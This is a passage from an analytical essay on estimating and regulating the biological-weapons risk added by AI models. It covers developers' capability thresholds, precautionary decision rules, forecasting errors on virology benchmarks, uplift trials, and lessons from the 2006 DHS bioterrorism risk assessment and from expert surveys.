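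Righetti favours targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. He argues that even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year should be weighed against other priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics.

### How developers decide

Developers don't publish break-even calculations for their biological safeguards. They rely mainly on capability thresholds and apply them with a good deal of judgement.

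OpenAI has treated its leading systems as "High" in biology as a precaution since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It applied the High safeguards to GPT-5 although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own threshold.

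Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help to novices, and the upper one, CB-2, concerns help to expert-backed teams. In May 2025 the company provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1, and it kept that position for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

The wording of Anthropic's two thresholds leaves much to the company's judgment. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, yet it treated the threshold as crossed. It treated CB-2 as not crossed, rejecting a literal reading under which many models pass. Both decisions may be sensible, but nobody could have predicted them from the text of the thresholds. The company said it would probably revise the wording, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold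 for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic again decided that its model had not reached the upper threshold when it released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes some of the results behind the decision. Graders estimated that the work participants did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the novelty of minor changes to existing work. The blogger agrees with the decision but objects that nobody has said what higher number would have changed it. This is a serious weakness, because if each model is only a little better than the last, a company that never says what result would change its decision can always conclude that the latest improvement was too small.

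Anthropic's present policy gives less weight to such yes-or-no decisions. According to *Section 2*, the version it adopted in February 2026 puts more emphasis on overall risk assessments, which the company publishes in regular reports. Access can also vary by user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available to biomedical organisations by application. This reduces the burden on legitimate research, provided that the vetting can tell legitimate applicants from dangerous ones.

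### "Cannot rule out" as a rule

OpenAI reversed the usual burden of proof when it treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence. Under this "cannot rule out" rule, a company adds safeguards unless tests show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, rather than waiting for tests to show that it has.

The same data can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the rule. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, the 95% interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks ran from about −10 to +7 percentage points. If the threshold were a gain of 5 points, the ordinary rule would not require safeguards, because the trial didn't show a gain that large. The precautionary rule would require them, because the trial didn't rule out such a gain.

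The two rules also create different incentives. Under the ordinary rule, a company can avoid safeguards by running trials too small to detect anything. Under the precautionary rule, a small trial does little to help it avoid them. If a trial had 500 people in each group, completion rates near 6% and no observed difference, the margin of error would shrink to about 3 percentage points either way, and the company could rule out a 5-point gain.

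Anthropic's policy similarly puts the burden of proof on the developer, calling for "a compelling argument" that a model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. But the policy doesn't specify which tests would make the argument compelling, so the company still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

No test can reduce a probability to zero, so a "cannot rule out" rule needs a stated level of confidence. The break-even calculation can help to set it. Suppose a company acts whenever it sees more than a 5% chance of a capability that would bring about Righetti's main scenario. For the $1 billion safeguard, that threshold is too high on Righetti's figures, where the break-even probability is 1.9%, and too low on the experts' medians, where it is 11%. A cheap filter is justified at a lower probability than withholding a model,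 so a single threshold for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and legal triggers

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits the harm itself, for example by capping added risk at 0.1 percentage points a year. Society cares about harm, but companies can test only capabilities. Righetti puts the added risk in his main scenario at about 1 percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10. Two careful assessors could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of almost any limit a regulator might choose.

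Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend expected harm as the measure for misuse thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* follows their approach by using risk models to help set capability thresholds and leaving release decisions to other considerations. This is reasonable because a disputed estimate can show that a threshold is far too high or too low, even when the estimate is too uncertain to decide a particular release.

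To set thresholds this way, a company has to say how much risk it will accept, and few come close. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining its tolerance for risk. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Google DeepMind's biological threshold, for instance, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which sounds like a risk threshold but contains no number. Outsiders can only infer such a company's tolerance from the safeguards it chooses.

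The definitions of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't include a probability above which the risk becomes unacceptable. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines the risk by the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar definition. Righetti's definition of an epidemic uses a toll of 10,000 deaths, so these laws cover much smaller attacks than his model does.

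SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that saved $1 billion by leaving out a promised safeguard might regard such a fine as a minor expense, so the law probably depends more on public scrutiny than on the penalty. Vague frameworks weaken that scrutiny too, because it is hard to identify when a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

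In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice and giving the EU AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the code, companies define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. The code is therefore more specific than SB 53 about how to set a threshold, but each company still proposes its own.

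### Acting early or waiting

Critics of precaution argue that it has no clear limit under deep uncertainty. Nobody can rule out a disaster from almost any powerful new tool, and an extreme enough scenario can justify any restriction, as the regret table showed. Restrictions can also lead to deaths, for example if a filter blocks a question about a virus from someone developing a vaccine.

These are strong objections to withholding a model because of one frightening scenario. They are weaker against a filter that a company can adjust within weeks, as Anthropic did with its biology blocks. A delay can also be short, which limits its drawbacks. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next models from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its protections, although no incident had prompted the decision.

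Waiting for decisive evidence is risky because that evidence might be an epidemic, and even ten years without one would prove little. If his main scenario has a 10% chance of holding, each year without the safeguard in the break-even example saves $1 billion but leads to 600 more expected deaths, valued at about $5.3 billion.

Supporters of waiting can reply that some evidence arrives before any attack, and that rules written too early may address the wrong danger. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Cases like this can show which kinds of help people seek, although "could support" doesn't establish what they intended. But a company can see these cases only if it already monitors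 how people use its models, so some safeguards have to be in place before this evidence can exist.

A developer cannot observe how people use an open-weight model on their own machines, and it cannot take the weights back after releasing them. It should therefore need stronger evidence of safety to release weights than to offer the same model through its own website. If the developer hosts the model, it can start with stricter safeguards and name the date or test result that will make it reconsider them.

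## Keeping the estimate current as the tools improve

In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, which TIME dates to between December 2024 and February 2025, most forecasters thought AI would need at least five more years to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and the institute and SecureBio found that it had already matched such a team.

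### Why the forecast was years out

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the forecast event as AI reaching the point where it "will outperform the top-performing team out of five teams of virologists", though elsewhere its summary refers to AI "matching" the team, a slightly lower bar. It reports that most participants "didn't think this would happen until after 2030". Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. By July 2025, the institute thought that a second capability, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

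The forecasters were partly wrong about what existing models could do. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already beat the median virologist on the test when it came out in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. The public didn't learn this until April 2025. Specialists may also have had little experience with the models. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had helped with the test, and all of them said they didn't use language models in their work.

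The wording of the question may also have misled forecasters, who could have read "match the top team" as doing the team's job, which is much harder than answering the test questions. The test's answers are a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio suggests that models match that consensus easily because their training data cover the whole field, while each specialist knows only part of it.

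It isn't clear when a model first matched a team of top virologists. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says the latest models of 2026 score 55–61% and describes that as level with such teams. If so, o3's 43.8% doesn't look like a match, unless the two comparisons used different questions or teams. The forecasters were off by years whichever date is right.

Extending the trend in scores would have predicted o3's result closely but overestimated GPT-5.5's. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a table of scores by release date, lists 19% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 35% for o1 in December 2024, a gain of about 2.4 points a month. At that rate, scores would have reached o3's 44% in late March 2025, about three weeks before its release. Continuing at the same rate from o3 would have predicted about 72% for April 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 52%.

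Moving every expert forecast a few years earlier wouldn't work either, because forecasters made the opposite mistake in the laboratory trial and expected AI to help novices far more than it did. Experts can underestimate how fast models' test scores will rise and still overestimate how much a model with those scores helps its users.

### From release to decision

Gemini 1.5 Pro had been available for about 14 months before the public learned that it could outscore the median virologist. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that the researchers had sent the results to AI companies months before publication. In response, xAI published a framework promising virology safeguards for future models, and OpenAI said it had added protections to the models it had released the week before. Anthropic had included the results in its model reports but had not proposed specific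 measures. The company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a system as "High" in biology that July.

Much of the delay came while SecureBio was still writing and checking the questions, before anyone had a result to act on. Faster decisions at the companies would have saved a few months, but having the test ready when the model came out could have saved much more.

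Laboratory trials take even longer. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, when their result was already several months old. Developers have released many models since.

| Model | Date | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
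| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 54% |

The first four scores come from TakeOverBench, whose table has no scores for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, two other important 2025 releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, but the results the blogger thezvi quotes for it include estimates of working time saved, which can't extend this series.

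The rise from 44% to 57% is weak evidence of how a new laboratory trial would turn out. Converted to single statements as before, it would mean judging 89% of them correctly instead of 85%. Why the novices failed is more informative. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, which found that models frequently gave incorrect advice and that tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. If newer models give better advice, the trial's finding of no clear benefit may already be out of date.

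### Tying the estimate to a capability

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, concluded that "current" language models posed no immediate risk. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which scored well above the virologists' average. A reader two years later has to work out which models "current" referred to and whether the conclusion would hold for better ones.

An assessor can avoid this by stating the risk as a function of what the tools can do. In Righetti's model, if only science graduates' laboratory success changes, the yearly risk is approximately

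0.13% + 0.031% × *L*,

where *L* is the percentage of graduates who could complete the laboratory stage with the best tool available. At his starting value of 1, the risk is 0.16%. At 5 it is 0.29%, and at 11 it is 0.47%. When a new trial gives a new value of *L*, anyone can update the estimate in a minute, and people who disagree about *L* can still use the same formula.

The formula needs a list of what it holds fixed: the number of would-be attackers, everyone else's abilities, and the safeguards in place. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* similarly separates the number of attempts, the chance of success, and the harm per success, so a revision can show which of them changed.

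A conditional estimate can depend on a date without anyone noticing. The institute's experts forecast the risk in 2028 on the assumption that AI achieved the results "in the first quarter of 2026". According to the institute, o3 matched the team almost a year before that. An expert who knew the earlier date in advance might have expected much stronger models by 2028 and given a figure higher than 1.5%. An assessor who applies the forecast to o3 without asking the experts again assumes that the extra year makes no difference.

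### Two ageing scenarios

Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by about 1.4. If the logarithm of this uplift doubles every year, the uplift itself is squared each year, reaching about 2.0 after one year and 3.8 after two. If instead novices are held back by physical work that better advice can't speed up, uplift stays at 1.4.

The table applies each uplift to everyone's laboratory success in Righetti's model and leaves intent unchanged.

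| Time since mid-2025 | Uplift if it grows | Risk added per year | Uplift if it stays flat | Risk added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.06 points | 1.4 | 0.06 points |
| One year | 2.0 | 0.16 points | 1.4 | 0.06 points |
| Two years | 3.8 | 0.46 points | 1.4 | 0.06 points |

The growth rate is assumed, not measured, and it can't continue for long. A third year would bring uplift to almost 15, but 20% of the biology PhDs succeed without AI, so their uplift can't exceed 5. On the cell task in the trial, 55% succeeded with the internet alone, which limits uplift there to about 1.8.

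The rule also fails when applied to the whole credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Two years of growth would turn that into 0.30 to 47. The lower end makes no sense, because it implies that AI becomes more of a hindrance as it improves. It would be better to add a yearly gain to the logarithm and give that gain its own range.

Repeating the trial with new models could distinguish between the scenarios, but perhaps not soon. If 6.6% of the internet group again completed the core tasks, an uplift of 2.0 would mean that about 13% of the model group did. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 340 people per group, more than four times as many as in the original trial. An uplift of 3.8 would mean about 25%, and 56 people per group would be enough. A trial of the original size would therefore probably not detect growth in uplift until the second year.

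Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the 2025 results and then asked them about such repeats. The median forecast for the model group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, much closer to the flat scenario. A result of 13% in 2026 would surprise most of them. The forecasters expected too much from AI in the first trial, but they may now be expecting too little.

Less expensive tests can provide evidence sooner. If testers reran the questions on which models had misled participants and the newer models answered correctly, growth in uplift would look more likely. If the answers improved but novices given them still failed, the physical bottleneck would be the better explanation. Automation could also ease that bottleneck. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a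 target protein by 40%. This doesn't help someone without access to such a laboratory, so the assessor should also track who can hire one.

### Indicators, expiry dates and triggers

A leading indicator is something measurable that tends to change before the risk does. It is most useful when the assessor has linked it to a particular model input and decided in advance how large a change should prompt a review. The triggers in this table are invented.

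| Indicator | Input it informs | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice given to novices in laboratory exercises | Laboratory success | The error rate halves |
| Access to robotic laboratories | Laboratory success | Individuals can hire one without vetting |
| Plots in which someone sought help from AI | Intent | One confirmed case |
| Ability of the best open-weight model | Share of AI's help that safeguards block | It matches the hosted model in the estimate |

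Some information about intent comes from outside biology. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several companies' AI tools in combat operations and weapons engineering. This weakens the assumption that violent groups will be slow to adopt the tools, though it doesn't show any interest in biological weapons.

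An estimate also needs an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it without a review. The assessor can set the date by working out how soon the faster scenario would change the decision. Suppose a government would act if AI added more than 0.5 points a year. In the growth scenario, AI would pass that limit about two years after mid-2025, so an estimate based on the trial could be used until mid-2027. If the limit were 0.1 points, the estimate would expire after six months, before Hong and colleagues had published. A government with the stricter limit can't wait for laboratory trials and has to rely on faster, less realistic tests.

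Surveying the experts again takes months, so it makes sense to do it only after large changes. TIME reported that when o3 passed the virology test, the institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted. Asking the same people matters because a different panel might give a different answer even if nothing had changed. An assessor could shorten the process by asking only about the inputs that the change affects. For example, a better laboratory result doesn't require asking again how many people die in a typical epidemic.

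Tests need replacing before models reach the top score. While checking the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If the experts are wrong on 10% of the questions, a model that is always right will score at most 90%, and a model that scores higher is repeating some of their mistakes. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's shift from testing what a model knows to testing whether it "meaningfully" expands harmful capabilities. ABC-Bench, a newer test, covers AI agents and dates from June 2026, according to the references in *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse dangerous requests.

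When testers replace a test, they should run both the old and new tests on the same few models. If models that score about 50% on the old test score about 20% on the new one, a threshold set at 50% can move to 20%. Without this comparison, a drop in scores caused by the change of test can look like a sudden fall in capability.

### Why a quiet year says little

The absence of an attack is a poor indicator of risk. Even ten years without one would barely help distinguish a low risk from one several times as high, so a single year provides almost no evidence. Also, someone who started work with this year's tools might need more than a year to succeed or give up.

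According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to carry out an attack rarely have deep biological expertise. AI could narrow that gap without any visible effect until someone who wants to attack gets its help. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project on its own, and rightly limits this finding to the present.

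Alarming predictions can be just as hard to learn from. In September 2026, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that "we're anticipating" a breakthrough moment for AI in biology and "potentially" a major bioweapon incident within a year. He gave no probability, so if neither happens, nobody will be able to measure how wrong he was.

### Safeguards and defences change too

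An estimate can go out of date even if AI stops improving, because the rules for buying synthetic DNA can change. According to TIME, the law in mid-2025 did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen the sequences customers ordered. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports the first serious bipartisan US bill to require screening, and Homeland Security News Wire links to a *Science* article on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA.

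An American rule alone would not justify lowering the risk to the 0.4% that experts gave for a world with safeguards, because their forecast assumed much more. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a package in which major economies require screening, developers prevent users from getting around their safeguards, and the law requires the weights of the most capable models to stay private. An assessor should check separately whether each condition is met and whether anyone enforces it.

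Open-weight models generally follow the best hosted models by months, so safeguards on a hosted model may only delay the added risk. In the earlier example, a model adds 0.04 points of yearly risk with safeguards, and an equally able open-weight model brings the total to 0.20. If the second model arrives nine months after the first, the added risk over two years is 0.75 × 0.04 + 1.25 × 0.20, or 0.28 points. Assuming that the safeguards keep working for the full two years gives 0.08. A developer should therefore report how long it expects the gap between the two models to last. Governments can use the same figure to decide how soon they need other defences.

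AI may strengthen some of those defences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its aims include speeding up work on vaccines and medicines and preventing misuse. In Righetti's model, defences that halved the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic would lower the risk after one year of the growth scenario from 0.32% back to 0.16%.

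The AI tool would still add risk if the same defences would exist without it. In that case the baseline also falls, from 0.16% to 0.08%, and the tool still adds 0.08 percentage points. Only defences that depend on the tool should count in its favour. Timing also matters, because a developer can release a model in a day, while a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing.

### How often to revise

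Revising the estimate after every release would sometimes mean reacting to noise. Anthropic's models scored 43%, 40% and 48% on the virology test between August and November 2025. An assessor tracking the company's latest release would have lowered the estimate in September and raised it in November, although attackers could have used the August model throughout. Tracking the best model available is better, but a score near 50% on 322 questions still has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The margin is smaller when comparing two models on the same questions.

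Frequent changes to the estimate cause problems for the people who rely on it. A company may need months to build a safeguard, and a regulator will find it hard to defend a rule based on a figure that changes every few weeks. But an estimate that stays fixed for too long can miss risk creep, the gradual buildup of small increases in risk.

A reasonable compromise is to revise the published estimate when new evidence would change it by a set factor, such as 2, and otherwise to review it on fixed dates. The change has to be measured from the last published estimate rather than from the previous model, so that in the earlier series of models that each raised the risk by 10%, the eighth would trigger a revision. Fixed dates also prevent a company from reviewing its estimate only when the news is good. Teran's horizon scan, which follows an edition for the previous winter, is an example of a regular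 review. In spring 2026 it found mostly steady, incremental progress in biological AI tools.

Anyone who revises the estimate should state whether the risk itself changed or only what people knew about it. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% in the three months between rounds, after the forecasters saw the trial results. AI hadn't become less capable in that time, but a reader who saw only the two figures might conclude that the danger was receding.

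Some people would raise an estimate quickly and lower it slowly, because missing a real increase could be much worse than a false alarm. That caution belongs in the decision rule. If the assessor builds it into the estimate and the regulator then adds a safety margin, they will count it twice, and nobody using the estimate will know how much of it is based on evidence.

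## How earlier assessments failed, and how to check a new one

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the US Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years. The department completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In 2008 a council committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. Several of the faults the committee found could easily recur in an assessment of AI tools.

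### What the department did

The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. According to the National Academies chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, analysts divided an attack into 17 stages and asked experts for the probability of each possible outcome at each stage. Each path through the stages was a scenario, and a computer multiplied the probabilities along that path by an estimate of the deaths. One agent had 1,184 scenarios and another had 192,928. The computer repeated the calculation 500 times, each time drawing the probabilities from the experts' ranges.

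The analysts then divided every result by the total for all 28 agents, so the average risks added up to 1. This gave officials the ranking they had asked for, but not an estimate of how many deaths to expect.

### What the committee found wrong

The committee objected most strongly to the fixed probabilities for terrorists' decisions. Engineers use the same method for nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at random, but terrorists choose what to do. If scientists had found that an agent was far deadlier than they thought, its estimated death toll would have risen, but not the probability that a terrorist would select it. The committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice instead of taking it from experts.

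The ranking also didn't show changes in the total risk. Suppose three agents account for 60, 30 and 10 expected deaths a year, which makes their shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If better detection prevents two-thirds of the deaths from each agent, the figures fall to 20, 10 and 3.3, but the shares don't change. Officials who saw only the shares couldn't tell that expected deaths had fallen by about 67 a year. Similarly, an AI assessment that gives uplift as a ratio without a baseline doesn't show how much risk AI adds.

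The committee found that the department's formula for repeated attacks was wrong. If a group that has succeeded once has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, it will carry out 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, attacks on average before someone stops it. The department's formula gave 1.25, and an attempted correction by its contractor, Battelle, gave 91. The committee chose the 90% only as an illustration, so the example doesn't show how much the mistake affected the ranking.

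Other parts of the model were more complicated than they needed to be. If an expert thinks an outcome's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, its overall probability is 20%, and the calculation of expected deaths needs only that figure. The committee therefore advised the department to ask for single probabilities instead of ranges. This advice is sound for one step, but it can fail when an expert could be wrong about two steps in the same way. If it is equally likely that both probabilities are 10% or that both are 30%, the chance of passing both steps is (0.1² + 0.3²)/2, or 5%, whereas multiplying 20% by 20% gives 4%. Ranges also show which inputs most need further research.

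The committee criticised the model of how diseases spread for requiring data that nobody had. The detailed results made the estimates look more precise than they were.

### The recommendations and the reply

The committee made 13 recommendations. Among other things, it told the department to define its terms, report actual probabilities and deaths, document the model well enough for outsiders to check it, and make it fast enough to test policies. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the report, proposes three ways to model terrorists' decisions:

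- a decision tree in which the terrorist always picks the most damaging option;
- a three-stage model in which the government invests in defences, the terrorist sees them and chooses an attack, and the government then limits the damage;
- a model based on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does.

The chapter also recommends red teams, in which people play the terrorists and try to beat the defences.

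Five committee members made the case to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that the department's method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have given that target and that weapon very small probabilities. This argument is weaker than the committee's others, because any attack described in such detail is unlikely, and a correct total adds up the probabilities of all similar attacks. For example, a thousand possible plots with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each add up to about 1%.

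In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) admitted only one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results. It complained that the committee had examined the wrong disease model, one proposed for the 2008 update, and that the 2006 assessment had used a model of that type for only 6 of the 28 agents. It also noted that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". According to the department, a much simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This is somewhat reassuring about the ranking, but it also suggests that the elaborate model added little.

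The department's best argument against the committee's alternatives was that the decision tree and the three-stage model assume a terrorist knows which choices will do the most harm. Even the government could not always predict that. A realistic model would have to include what terrorists believe would happen, and there is even less evidence about that.

DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the changes in the 2008 version would not have altered the committee's judgement. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still asking DHS for more specific guidance on how officials should use its assessments.

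### Attackers who adapt

Gerald Brown, a committee member, and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox developed the main objection further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argue that an attacker's probability of acting depends on what the attacker knows, which the defender may not be able to find out.

In one example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect fully against one plan, which would cut the deaths from a successful attack using that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst who treats the attacker's choice as fixed would expect plan B and protect only against that.

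The table shows expected deaths. In the first three rows, the attacker wants only the best chance of success and ignores the defences. The last row extends the example to an attacker who sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible.

| What the attacker knows | Protect only against B | Protect partly against both |
|---|---|---|
| The two probabilities | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
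| Whether each plan will work (picks A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| The two probabilities and the defences | 300,000 | 120,000 |

In the second row, B has a 60% chance of working and killing 100,000 people. If B fails, the attacker switches to A, which has a 30% chance of working and killing a million. The expected death toll is 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000, or 180,000. In the last row, protecting against B drives the attacker to A, so the defence makes the forecast wrong.

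Protecting only against B is better in just one row. Partial protection never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths, so a defender who doesn't know which row applies should prefer it. This is the kind of robust policy described earlier.

Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox give an invented record of attacks by elite and ordinary members of a group:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
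|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is about twice as likely as type A to succeed, whether elite or ordinary members attempt it. Type A looks more dangerous in the last row only because elite members usually chose it, and a defender who saw only that row would protect against type A. Success rates from databases of real plots have the same weakness, because they partly reflect which people attempted which kinds of attack.

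Ezell, Bennett and colleagues had defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that no single method was likely to be enough, and that a probability can describe what analysts currently know about terrorists just as it describes what engineers know about a machine. DHS had also said in its reply that its intelligence experts considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. In a separate response, Brown and Cox (2011) wrote that such probabilities may be "worse than useless" when attackers know things that analysts don't.

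Which side is right depends on what the estimate is for. A rate of intent per million people can be a reasonable input to an estimate of total risk, just as police can predict roughly how many burglaries a city will have next year without knowing how each burglar thinks, although bioterrorism is too rare for anyone to know its rate well. The rate is a poor guide to the effect of a safeguard on one AI model, because an attacker may move to another model, as a burglar may go next door when one house gets a better lock. An assessor should therefore ask experts how often people would attempt an attack under each policy, and what those people would do when a safeguard stopped them.

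Publishing an estimate can also change the risk. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who chooses the attack that the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. The ranking then comes true even if the analysts drew it up at random. A public ranking of AI models by how much they would help an attacker might have a similar effect.

### Two expert surveys

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 national security specialists, who on average gave a 33% chance of a major biological attack somewhere in the world within ten years. *Assessing the bioweapons threat* (Boddie and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) reported a Delphi study of about 60 experts, who on average gave a 57.5% chance that a biological attack would make more than 100 people ill within ten years. Individual answers ranged from 1% to 100%. No attack of the kind described is publicly known to have occurred in either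 decade.

This refutes anyone who answered 100%, but it is much weaker evidence against the averages. The chance of a decade without an attack was 67% if the 33% average was right, and 42.5% if the 57.5% average was right. Someone who thought 57.5% and 5% equally plausible before the second decade should afterwards favour 5% by 69 to 31, because a quiet decade was 2.2 times as likely under the lower figure. If 57.5% was right each time, the chance of three quiet decades in a row would be about 8%.

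The historical rate of such attacks was already a better reason to doubt the 57.5%. The Rajneeshee poisoning of 1984 is the only well-documented terrorist attack between 1970 and 2014 that clearly met the description. One attack in 45 years implies about a 20% chance of at least one in a decade. The experts may have had good reasons to expect more, such as cheaper technology, but a careful survey would have included the historical rate and a question about why the next decade would be so different.

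Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasting as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guesses on such questions. That is too harsh as a general verdict, because Tetlock's later tournaments found forecasters who did much better than chance. But most of those tournaments' questions had answers within about a year, so the forecasters' success doesn't show that anyone can forecast a rare attack over a decade.

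### Similar models with very different answers

Laboratory accidents are a separate risk, but a dispute about them shows how widely two estimates can differ. In 2015 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier estimated that his laboratory would have an infection with the virus he studied less than once in a million years. Lynn Klotz, a biochemist, used recorded infections in American high-security laboratories to estimate that a typical one has a 0.2% to 0.3% chance of an infection each year, which is at least 2,000 times Fouchier's figure.

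Fouchier had started with a general infection rate and reduced it for each of his laboratory's extra precautions. If three precautions each stop 90% of infections and fail independently, only 1 infection in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 1 in 20 infections begins with a mistake that defeats all three at once, about 50 in 1,000 get through. Klotz's figure avoids this problem because it is based on real infections, including those caused by such mistakes, but it may be too high for an unusually careful laboratory.

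The same problem arises with nuclear terrorism. The political scientist John Mueller lists 20 barriers that a terrorist group would have to get past to explode a nuclear bomb. If the group has a 50% chance of overcoming each one, its overall chance is about one in a million. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, published a model in 2006 with fewer steps and several groups making attempts. His illustrative inputs gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack over ten years.

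The two figures are not directly comparable, because Mueller's is for one attempt and Bunn's is for all attempts in a decade. But the gap comes mostly from inputs that nobody can measure. Raising the chance of passing each of Mueller's barriers from 50% to 80% makes the overall chance of success 1 in 87, about 12,000 times as high. The lack of an attack since 2006 doesn't show which estimate is right, because even Bunn's figure implies about a 50% chance of two decades without one.

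### False alarms and missed programmes

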